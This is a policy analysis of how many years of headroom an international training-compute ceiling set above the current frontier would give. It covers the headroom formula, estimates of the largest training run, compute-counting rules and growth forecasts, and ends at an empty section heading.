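# How many years of headroom a training-compute ceiling above the frontier would provide

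## What a training-compute ceiling is and how its headroom is calculated

A training-compute ceiling is a fixed maximum on the amount of calculation that any developer may use to train a single AI model. During training, a developer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model using huge quantities of text and other data. Training occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. The frontier is the largest training run so far. Developers do not publish the size of every run, so outsiders can be confident only about the known frontier, the largest run with a public estimate, which is about 5 x 10^26 FLOP (a five followed by 26 zeros).

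Several writers on AI risk have proposed a ceiling of this kind as the core of an international agreement. A ceiling at or below the frontier would stop some developers' work as soon as it took effect. If governments instead set it at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the frontier, it would have no effect until a developer was ready for a run of that size. Headroom is the time between setting the ceiling and the first run large enough to reach it. States would need that time to locate the chips, set up inspections and agree on what happens once developers reach the ceiling, so it matters whether they would have one year or ten.

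### Counting training compute

The compute of a training run is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), the share of that speed achieved in practice (the utilisation), and the length of the run in seconds. Analysts add up chips of different kinds by converting them into H100-equivalents. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, gives a small example in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. It calculates that sixteen H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which holds only if the chips run at peak speed throughout. At a utilisation of one third, the same chips would need six years, and a run at the known frontier, 500 times as large,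 would keep 100,000 H100s busy for about 174 days (own calculations).

The *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, give a strict definition of a model's training compute: every computation that could have affected the finished model. This includes data preparation. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model, adds to the compute of the model it started from. The total for a distilled model, a small model that learns from a larger one's output, includes the larger model's compute as well as its own. Trial runs that people look at and throw away do not count. The strict total matches the customary one for a single model that learned only from human-written data, but much current training uses data that other models generated, and the two totals can then differ.

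MIRI objects to limiting models' capabilities instead of compute, arguing that nobody knows what a model can do until training is over, by which time a dangerous model would already exist. A developer can estimate a training run's FLOP before starting it, and outsiders can check the figure by monitoring the chips. However, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes compute as an imperfect proxy for risk and recommends compute thresholds only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. A bill in the US Congress uses such a threshold to decide which systems fall under a federal evaluation programme, defining an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A ceiling is stricter, since no amount of evaluation lets a developer exceed it.

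### Why set it above the frontier

The practical case for a high ceiling is that signatories give up little at first. No developer has to abandon a run or withdraw a model, and no country loses a lead it already holds. A high ceiling is also easier to police. MIRI, which favours a very low limit, concedes that 100,000 chips on a 10^26 FLOP run are much more noticeable than 1,000 chips on a 10^24 FLOP run. And if the dangerous systems are some way beyond present ones, a low limit blocks a lot of useful AI with no safety benefit.

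However, nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and argues that it is sensible to brake hard. It also thinks that current models may be close to some of the abilities that worry it most, above all the ability to carry out AI research unaided. If the dangerous level lies between today's frontier and the ceiling, developers can reach it without breaking any rule. The choice between the two positions therefore depends on a guess about where that level is. A headroom calculation can show how soon developers would reach the ceiling, but not how much compute is dangerous.

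### The formula

Let C be the size of the largest run on the day the ceiling takes effect, and let g be the growth factor, the number by which the largest run is multiplied each year. After t years the largest run is C x g^t. If the ceiling stands at M times the frontier, a developer reaches it when

C x g^t = M x C

The starting size C cancels, which leaves g^t = M. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

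**years of headroom = ln(multiple) / ln(growth factor)**

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a ceiling 100 times above the frontier provides ln(100) / ln(4) = 4.61 / 1.39, or 3.3 years of headroom. Measured growth has been four to five times a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a doubling about every six months since the early 2010s, or fourfold growth a year. The table applies the formula at both ends of this range, assuming constant growth.

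| Ceiling, as a multiple of the frontier | Ceiling in FLOP | Years at 4x a year | Years at 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 x 10^27 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 5 x 10^28 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 5 x 10^29 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Each further factor of ten in the ceiling adds 1.7 years at the slower growth rate and 1.4 at the faster. Raising a ceiling from 100 to 1,000 times the frontier therefore allows runs ten times as large but adds less than two years of headroom. Ten years of headroom at the slower rate of four times a year would require a ceiling about a million times the frontier. Aguirre notes that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to effect. By the same arithmetic, giving governments that long would require a ceiling between 130 and 280 times the frontier.

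Headroom depends on the growth factor only through its logarithm, so errors in the factor change the result fairly little while growth is fast. Raising the factor from four to five shortens the headroom by only about a seventh, and halving the headroom would take a factor of sixteen. Slower growth has a much larger effect, because the logarithm falls toward zero as the factor approaches one. At two times a year, every figure in the 4x column doubles, so the highest ceiling lasts ten years. At one and a half times a year, the three ceilings last 5.7, 11.4 and 17 years. The headroom therefore depends much less on whether growth is four or five times a year than on whether it continues at anything like that rate.

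Misjudging the size of the frontier by a given factor changes the headroom by the same amount of time, however high the ceiling is. If a developer has already carried out a run twice as large as any with a public estimate, and training compute grows fourfold a year, the frontier would reach a ceiling that negotiators had set in FLOP from the known frontier half a year sooner. A counting rule that doubled the total for the newest models would have the same effect. Half a year is about 30 per cent of the headroom under the lowest ceiling in the table and 10 per cent under the highest.

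This calculation assumes smooth, steady growth. Developers carry out only a few very large runs, so the frontier moves in jumps and could reach the ceiling some months before or after the calculated date. The growth rate can also change from year to year. In that case, one multiplies the yearly growth factors together until the product reaches the ceiling's multiple of the current frontier. If the frontier grows by factors of five, four, three and two in successive years, it reaches 5, 20, 60 and then 120 times its starting level, and a developer would reach a ceiling of 100 times that level after about 3.7 years.

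### Published proposals, converted into years

A ceiling set above every existing model can still give only about half a year of headroom. *How to not build AGI*, the eighth chapter of Aguirre's essay, proposes a hard limit on the total compute that goes into any model's output, "starting at" 10^27 FLOP, and a second limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on the speed at which a model may run. According to a footnote, the first figure was larger than any system then in existence. The largest run with a public estimate when the essay appeared was that of xAI's Grok 3, at about 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP. The cap was about 2.2 times that, so the formula gives 0.56 years of headroom if frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and 0.48 years if it grows fivefold.

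His example implementation schedule allows about a year for American regulators to register large runs and for chip makers to build in the necessary controls. On the trend, some developer would have been ready to pass 10^27 FLOP before these measures were in place. To deal with this, the plan begins with the US executive branch asking companies not to start any run that might exceed the limit, so in practice it would have begun to constrain their plans immediately. In late 2026, the known frontier is still only about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, so either growth has slowed or the largest developers no longer publish enough for anyone to estimate their runs.

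MIRI's proposed agreement leaves no headroom because it is meant to hold AI at or below its present level. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes prohibiting training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper threshold is 1/500 of the known frontier, so the formula gives a headroom of between minus 3.9 and minus 4.5 years, which is how long ago a frontier growing at the usual rate would have passed that threshold (arithmetic). The agreement would prohibit training new models with as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two open models well short of the frontier that took about 4 x 10^24 and 5 x 10^24 FLOP. People could still use existing models.

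In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the legislative proposal that came closest to a compute limit that autumn. Its threshold is also below the frontier. The bill would pause work on advanced AI systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure subject to yearly adjustment, according to Teknofilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno*. That is one-fiftieth of the known frontier. The pause would last until a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. The bill would also commit the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in November, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

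Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed on 30 November that regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He prefers this to caps on compute but gave no values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day, OpenAI called for industry-wide limits tied to how well developers can monitor their models, as Anews reported in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested the idea a week earlier without naming an initial level, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. There seems to have been no official proposal for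 a FLOP ceiling above the frontier during these months.

Unlike FLOP, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms. Better algorithms get more capability from the same FLOP, so a ceiling provides fewer years of headroom in capability than in compute. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, puts the yearly gain from algorithms at two to six times. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the compute of the largest run grows fourfold, effective compute grows twelvefold. Developers would then reach the capability that today would take 100 times the frontier's compute in about 1.9 years, while the compute itself would take 3.3 years to grow that much.

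A high ceiling would probably do little to slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past innovations researchers could still have developed under various caps, and concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow such progress dramatically. Even the caps that might slow it are only a hundredth to a tenth of the compute that frontier models used in 2025. Aguirre proposes letting an international agency lower the limit as algorithms improve. If the ceiling started at 100 times the frontier and the agency cut it to a third of its level each year, while training runs grew fourfold a year, runs would reach the ceiling after the same 1.9 years.

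## How large the largest training run is today

All the headroom figures above start from a frontier of about 5 x 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate of the training compute of Grok 4, released by xAI in July 2025. Epoch AI is a non-profit research institute that keeps a large public database of AI models. Its summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in September 2026, and *AI scaling*, its running list of work on the subject, has no newer estimate up to 18 November. The known frontier is therefore 17 months old as of December 2026.

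### Where the estimate comes from

xAI has not published Grok 4's training compute. Epoch AI took the known details of the training of its predecessor, Grok 3, assumed a factor by which xAI had scaled it up, and arrived at 246 million H100-hours. That is what 100,000 H100s deliver in about 102 days, and at rental prices of around $2 an hour it would cost some $490 million. The institute warns that xAI's public statements are often vague and that there is "significant uncertainty" around the figure.

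Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires the chip's peak speed and its utilisation. At full speed, Grok 4's 246 million H100-hours would come to 8.8 x 10^26 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 per cent of peak, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which would put Grok 4 at 2.6 to 4.4 x 10^26. The published estimate of 5 x 10^26 implies 57 per cent, unless xAI did part of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 carries out about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit kind. Grok 4's training run may therefore have been somewhat smaller than the published estimate.

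When a developer publishes a model's design, analysts can estimate its training compute by counting operations, without working from the hardware. Running a model once over a token (a word or piece of a word) takes about two FLOP for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, and Epoch AI puts its training compute at 3.8 x 10^25 FLOP, which at that rate corresponds to about 15.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI prefers this method because it doesn't require guessing how fully the hardware was used.

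Some developers disclose neither a model's design nor the hardware used to train it. Analysts can estimate training compute for these models by fitting a curve to the test scores of models with known compute and reading off how much a given score would normally take. Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute and found it wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.1 to 5. The estimate for DeepSeek-v2 was 4.6 times too high. The method also fails for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and so score better than their training compute alone would predict. Epoch AI therefore gave no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nearly all leading models since then have been reasoning models, so the method became unusable for developers that disclose little at about the time the record for the largest training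 run stopped rising.

Epoch AI is 90 per cent confident that its training-compute estimates are within a factor of three of the true value for its most precise grade, ten for the middle grade and 31 for the most speculative. If training compute grows fourfold a year, those factors work out to 0.8, 1.7 and 2.5 years of headroom. If a ceiling were set at ten times the estimated frontier, a tenfold underestimate would eliminate the headroom and a tenfold overestimate would double it. Epoch rated its Grok 3 estimate as high-precision, but its Grok 4 estimate builds on that one and adds an assumption about scale-up.

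### A rough figure for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without disclosing its size, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes, but enough is public to estimate it roughly. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called it "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, identified them as Grace Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, according to The Next Web (2026). The run lasted 90 to 120 days, according to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), which gives no source for that figure.

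Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the combined speed of 3.7 million chips of this generation at 2 x 10^22 FLOP/s. At that speed per chip, 100,000 of them running for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.4 x 10^27 FLOP, or 2.8 times the estimate for Grok 4. That speed is for 8-bit arithmetic, so if OpenAI trained in 16-bit, the total would be half as large, at 7 x 10^26 FLOP.

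The true figure could be much lower or higher. In an analysis of other developers' costs, Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of only 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Ninety days of 16-bit training at 15 per cent would be about 3 x 10^26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 used, while 120 days of 8-bit training at 50 per cent would be 2.8 x 10^27. Astra probably used more training compute than Grok 4, but the public facts do not prove it.

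Some press accounts would imply a far larger run. Soha's *CEO NVIDIA Jensen Huang chúc mừng OpenAI, nói AGI đã đến* took Huang to mean 100,000 complete systems instead of 100,000 chips, a reading that Brockman's wording rules out. Each system is a rack of 72 GPUs drawing about 140 kilowatts, so 100,000 would need 14 gigawatts, roughly fifteen times the power capacity of the largest AI data centre.

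### Why the record has hardly moved

The record for the largest known training run has barely risen since Grok 3 came out in February 2025. Grok 3 took an estimated 4.6 x 10^26 FLOP, and the current record, held by Grok 4, is about 9 per cent higher 22 months later. Either developers have carried out much larger runs without disclosing them, or no one has carried one out.

Developers have had the hardware for larger runs. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest site could complete more than twenty runs the size of GPT-4's every month. GPT-4 took 2.1 x 10^25 FLOP, so that site could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about five weeks. By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the capacity of one Memphis data centre at 1.1 million H100-equivalents. A run using all of it for 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation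 would reach 2.9 x 10^27 FLOP.

Outsiders might not have noticed such a run. The exact compute of most frontier models is often proprietary, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone will pass 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Epoch AI counts only publicly announced models whose compute it can estimate. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 topped its capability index, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*, which contains no compute estimate for either.

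There is also evidence that nobody did a much larger run in 2025. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, its pretraining would have needed 10^27 FLOP, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, an online analysis, estimates that the biggest models of late 2025, probably Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, used 10 to 25 times GPT-4's compute for pretraining, or a bit more. That is 2 to 5 x 10^26 FLOP, no more than Grok 4, though later training stages would add to it. This estimate is an informed guess, since neither Google nor Anthropic has published a figure.

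Brockman's remark is better evidence, because he is in a position to know. If Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the company probably did not secretly complete a run several times the size of Grok 4 before 2026. The remark has no bearing on Google, which trains on its own chips, or on Anthropic. The real frontier is probably above Grok 4 but below the old trend, at around 1 to 3 x 10^27 FLOP. If Astra took 1.4 x 10^27 FLOP, the largest run grew about 2.4-fold a year between July 2025 and September 2026.

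### What an unseen frontier does to a ceiling

Suppose instead that growth did continue, unseen, at four to five times a year. Starting from Grok 4, the real frontier in December 2026 would be 3.6 to 4.9 x 10^27 FLOP (arithmetic). A ceiling signed then at ten times Grok 4, or 5 x 10^27, would last three months at fourfold growth and about five days at fivefold growth. Starting the same projection from Grok 3 gives 5.8 to 8.8 x 10^27, already above the ceiling. That projection is probably too high, because Grok 3 was a jump, using seven times the compute estimated for GPT-4.5, which came out the same month.

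The table shows the headroom from December 2026 for three possible sizes of the actual frontier. In each cell, the longer time assumes fourfold growth from then on, and the shorter time assumes fivefold growth.

| Real frontier in December 2026 | Ceiling of 5 x 10^27 | Ceiling of 5 x 10^28 | Ceiling of 5 x 10^29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 x 10^26 (Grok 4 is still the largest) | 1.7 to 1.4 years | 3.3 to 2.9 years | 5.0 to 4.3 years |
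| 1.4 x 10^27 (rough figure for Astra) | 0.9 to 0.8 years | 2.6 to 2.2 years | 4.2 to 3.7 years |
| 3.6 to 4.9 x 10^27 (unseen growth on trend) | 0.2 to 0 years | 1.9 to 1.4 years | 3.6 to 2.9 years |

Using the rough figure for Astra cuts the headroom by nearly half under the lowest ceiling and by about a seventh under the highest. A ceiling at 100 times Grok 4's training compute would give at least 1.4 years of headroom, even if training compute had kept growing unseen at the full rate.

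Negotiators could avoid the problem by setting the ceiling at a multiple of the real frontier, but developers would then have to declare their largest runs and inspectors would have to check the records. If the real frontier is 3.6 to 4.9 x 10^27 FLOP, a ceiling ten times higher would restore the full 1.4 to 1.7 years of headroom, but it would also allow runs seven to ten times as large as a ceiling of ten times Grok 4 would. Developers would also have a reason to overstate their runs, since each FLOP added to the declared frontier would raise the ceiling by ten. A ceiling fixed in FLOP from public estimates would not need declarations, but negotiators would not know how much headroom it gives.

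### What counts as training compute

Two inspectors with full access to a developer's records could still get different totals for the same model if they counted differently. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, sets out counting rules. Operations count equally whether they are 8-bit or 16-bit. Developers leave out discarded versions of the model and calculations repeated only to save memory. Models trained separately and then joined by further training count as one, but a separate safety filter that runs beside a chatbot does not count towards the chatbot's total.

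The Forum also accepts a simpler method, multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak speed with no allowance for utilisation. For Grok 4 that would give 8.8 x 10^26 FLOP instead of 5 x 10^26, which would reduce headroom by 0.4 years if training compute grows fourfold a year. Counting all number formats equally also reduces headroom, because a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gets about twice the FLOP from the same chips.

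The gap between the two methods is widest for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model makes many attempts at a task and the developer's software rewards the successful ones. Chips run far below their peak speed while the model produces these attempts. Epoch AI assumes a utilisation of 5 to 20 per cent for this stage, so a count at peak speed would overstate the operations five- to twentyfold. The stage is also growing. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. If pretraining was the same size for both models, the two published estimates imply only about 4 x 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning in Grok 4, or 9 per cent of its total (arithmetic). If xAI had instead used as many FLOP on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the total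 would be about 9 x 10^26.

Synthetic data, meaning training text written by other models, could matter more. Aguirre's strict definition counts the compute used to produce it. The Forum's principles have no rule for it, and Epoch AI does not list it among its inclusions. By the operation count above, writing a token takes about a third of the compute of training on it, if the two models are the same size. A model trained entirely on such text would have a strict total one third higher than its customary one. If the developer kept only one token in ten, the strict total would be 4.3 times the customary one, which equals just over a year of headroom at fourfold annual growth (arithmetic).

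For a model built on an older one, Epoch AI includes the base model's pretraining compute in the total but records fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Under a ceiling, counting fine-tuning separately could open a loophole. If the ceiling were 5 x 10^27 FLOP, a developer could pretrain a base model with 4 x 10^27 and then put it through three more rounds of training at 10^27 each. The finished model would have used 7 x 10^27, although no single stage exceeded the ceiling. To close the loophole, an agreement would have to add up the compute from every stage, as Aguirre's definition does.

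None of these rules covers the experiments developers run before the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* uses "training compute" to mean only the compute for the final run, and says GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included.

Negotiators would also have to count the compute in today's largest run the same way as in later ones. If they used the customary count of 5 x 10^26 for today's run, set the ceiling at ten times that, and then enforced the strict definition on a developer that relied on heavily filtered synthetic data, the 1.7 years of headroom in the table would shrink to about seven months.

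## If growth continues at four to five times a year

The growth factor of four to five in the calculations above comes from a 2024 Epoch AI study. Its researchers had 333 training-compute estimates for notable models released between 2010 and May 2024, more than three times as many as in their 2022 study. A notable model is one with a highly cited paper, a record on a recognised test, historical importance or many users. The researchers recommended four to five times a year as the baseline for future growth, before allowing for any bottlenecks or speed-ups.

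### How Epoch AI measured the growth

If a quantity grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. The researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's training compute against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. A slope of 0.6 a year on a base-10 scale means that compute grows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about fourfold, each year. To see how much the slope depended on which models happened to be in the database, they repeatedly drew random samples from it and refitted the line to each sample. The 90 per cent intervals in the table show where nine-tenths of those slopes fell.

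| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Frontier models | from 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Frontier models, recent years only | from about 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6 to 4.9 |
| Largest language models | from mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1 to 7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest models | from August 2017 | 5.3 | 2.5 to 10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | from July 2012 | 4.9 | 3.8 to 6.1 |
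| Meta's largest models | from July 2015 | 7.1 | 4.8 to 10.1 |

The frontier figures matter most for a ceiling because it affects the largest run long before it affects a typical notable model. Epoch AI counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The trend line runs through the middle of that group, so the largest run at any given time usually lies above it. The largest run grows at the same rate as the trend only while the ratio between them stays constant, and a single developer can raise that ratio by jumping ahead, as xAI did with Grok 3.

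Counting the ten largest models rather than some other number makes little difference. With any cut-off between the five and the twenty largest, growth since 2010 is between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. The choice of period matters more. A line with a bend around 2018 fits the frontier clearly better than a straight one, and growth after the bend is 4.2 times a year. The researchers weren't sure why growth slowed, but they suggest that developers before 2018 were using much less compute than they could have had, and that runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP then required large dedicated clusters. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, OpenAI had measured a doubling every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Extrapolating that rate would have given estimates that were far too high within a few years.

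The growth estimate also excludes two outliers, DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which used most of their compute to simulate games. Including them lowers growth since 2018 to 3.3 times a year, which would lengthen the headroom under a ceiling of 1,000 times the frontier from 5.0 to 5.8 years. That lower growth rate now looks obsolete because the two systems would no longer stand out. A later list from Epoch AI puts them at 3.4 x 10^20 and 6.5 x 10^20 FLOP, less than a tenth of what a translation model had used in 2016.

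The 2024 study also checked the growth rate against models that set compute records. GPT-3 took 3 x 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Fourfold yearly growth from there predicts a largest model of 10^25 FLOP in March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 x 10^25 in December 2023, when Google announced Gemini Ultra. Fivefold growth predicts 3 x 10^25 and 8 x 10^25 for the same dates. Epoch AI's estimates for the two models, 2 x 10^25 and 5 x 10^25, both fall within these ranges. Extending the projection to July 2025, more than a year past the study's data, gives 3.7 x 10^26 to 1.2 x 10^27 FLOP (calculated for this report). Grok 4, at 5 x 10^26, is near the lower end.

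The projection has fit less well since then. For December 2026 it gives 2.6 x 10^27 to 1.1 x 10^28 FLOP, while the real frontier is probably around 1 to 3 x 10^27. The record has grown an average of 3.8-fold a year since GPT-3 if GPT-6 Astra took 1.4 x 10^27 FLOP, but only 3.1-fold if no model has exceeded Grok 4's training compute.

Epoch AI's current estimate of compute growth is at the upper end of its 2024 range. Its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020, or a doubling every 5.2 months. Over that time the training compute of the five largest models has grown about 10,000-fold. Epoch AI's summary of its findings gives a 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year. The largest run with a public estimate dates from July 2025, so the fivefold figure probably describes growth up to then better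 than growth since.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute is a product, so its growth factor is the product of its parts' growth factors. Epoch AI fitted a separate line to each of three parts, using the ten largest models at any time since 2018. A part's share of the growth is the logarithm of its growth factor divided by the sum of all three logarithms. The number of chips accounts for 0.52 / 1.29, or about 40 per cent, of the growth.

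| Source of growth | Yearly factor | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips per run | 1.69 | 1.50 to 1.91 | 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53 | 1.37 to 1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36 to 1.48 | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6-fold growth a year, less than the 4.2-fold growth that the researchers measured directly for total compute. They attribute the gap to missing data, since they know the chip count for some models and the run length for others. For models where they know all three factors, the product grows 4.3-fold a year. They left out utilisation, which might add a factor of about 1.1, because they had figures for only 22 models. Among the five largest models, the number of chips accounts for nearly half of the growth.

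Money, power and chip supply limit how many chips developers can add. Epoch AI expects training runs to reach their longest economical length, about nine months, around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep total compute growing at the same rate.

The growth can also be divided into higher spending and cheaper computation. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the measured fivefold. Higher spending therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. If spending stopped rising, cheaper computation alone would take 11.5 years to increase the compute used in the largest run a hundredfold.

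### Calendar dates for the three ceilings

The table shows when training compute would reach each ceiling at these growth rates, including the sixfold annual growth at the top of Epoch AI's interval. The first three rows start from Grok 4 in July 2025, with ceilings at multiples of its 5 x 10^26 FLOP. The last three assume that negotiators learn the size of the real frontier on 1 December 2026 and set the ceiling at a multiple of it. All the dates are this report's own calculations.

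| Ceiling | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | At 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times Grok 4 | March 2027 | December 2026 | October 2026 |
| 100 times Grok 4 | November 2028 | May 2028 | February 2028 |
| 1,000 times Grok 4 | July 2030 | October 2029 | May 2029 |
| 10 times the real frontier | July 2028 | May 2028 | March 2028 |
| 100 times the real frontier | March 2030 | October 2029 | June 2029 |
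| 1,000 times the real frontier | November 2031 | March 2031 | October 2030 |

The two starting points are seventeen months apart, so the date when training compute would reach each ceiling shifts by the same amount. If compute had grown sixfold a year, it would already have reached a ceiling of ten times Grok 4's training compute.

Those earliest dates are probably too early, because the record has apparently fallen behind the trend since Grok 4. If the real frontier is 1 to 3 x 10^27 FLOP now and growth returns to four to five times a year, the frontier would reach 5 x 10^27 between March 2027 and January 2028, 5 x 10^28 between August 2028 and September 2029, and 5 x 10^29 between February 2030 and May 2031. These ranges are wide mostly because the present frontier is uncertain.

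### Published forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models would exceed various amounts of training compute. Kumar and Manning start from the total compute used for AI worldwide, which grows 4.1-fold a year in their median case. That figure is a weighted average of a detailed forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3, with the forecast weighted three times as heavily. They assign 40 per cent of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and running finished models.

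The largest run receives roughly 5 to 50 per cent of each year's training compute. The rest goes to smaller models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest typically took about 90 per cent. Kumar and Manning ran the model 1,000 times with different random values for the uncertain quantities. Their median counts appear below, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

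| By the end of | Models above 10^27 FLOP | Models above 10^28 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2 (0 to 5) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| 2027 | 10 (1 to 20) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| 2028 | 27 (9 to 56) | 3 (0 to 8) |

They forecast no model above 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2028. That is slower than the trend from Grok 4, which would put the first run above 10^28 FLOP between May and September 2027. One reason is that the share of compute used for training drops from 40 to 30 per cent, which reduces the calculated growth in total training compute in 2027 to about threefold. They also expect more developers to train at the largest scale, which leaves a smaller share for any single run.

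So far, even this slower forecast looks slightly high. Kumar and Manning expected seven models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2025, with an interval of 3 to 11. Epoch AI's list, which runs to September 2025, has three (Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4). GPT-4.5 is doubtful, because the list puts it at 2.1 x 10^26 FLOP, about three times the estimate used for the comparison with Grok 3 in the previous section. Undisclosed models could make up the difference between three and seven. Kumar and Manning's median for the end of 2026 is 24 models, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 30 for the start of 2027.

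Kumar and Manning also applied their method to the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90 per cent intervals. They chose the model's settings using data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the years they tested, so this is weaker evidence for the forecast than they suggest by calling it considerable. They acknowledge that some settings rest on only six data points.

Their results also suggest that several developers would reach a ceiling within a year of the first. They expect six to eight new models each year from 2025 to 2028 to be within about a factor of three of the largest in training compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, a developer at a third of the ceiling would need about ten months to reach it.

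The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question on 10^27 FLOP closes on 1 June 2027 and takes separate answers for American and other developers. If training compute had grown four to five times a year from Grok 4, a model would have reached that level between December 2025 and January 2026, nearly a year and a half before the deadline. The rough range for Astra, 0.7 to 1.4 x 10^27 FLOP, spans the threshold. The organisers will settle the question using a developer's own statement if there is one, then Epoch AI's estimates, and will consult experts if neither exists. Forecasters therefore have to judge how much developers will disclose as well as how much compute they will use.

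Other forecasters expect slower growth later in the decade. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and having the hardware. That applies mainly to a company's total stock of chips, and Epoch AI thinks training runs may still grow fivefold a year for a while if developers give them a larger share of the stock. An online forecast, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, projects that the largest model of 2031 will use 11 times as much pretraining compute as that of 2028. That works out to growth of 2.2 times a year, and at that rate a ceiling of 100 times the frontier would last nearly six years.

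### Whether training data could run out first

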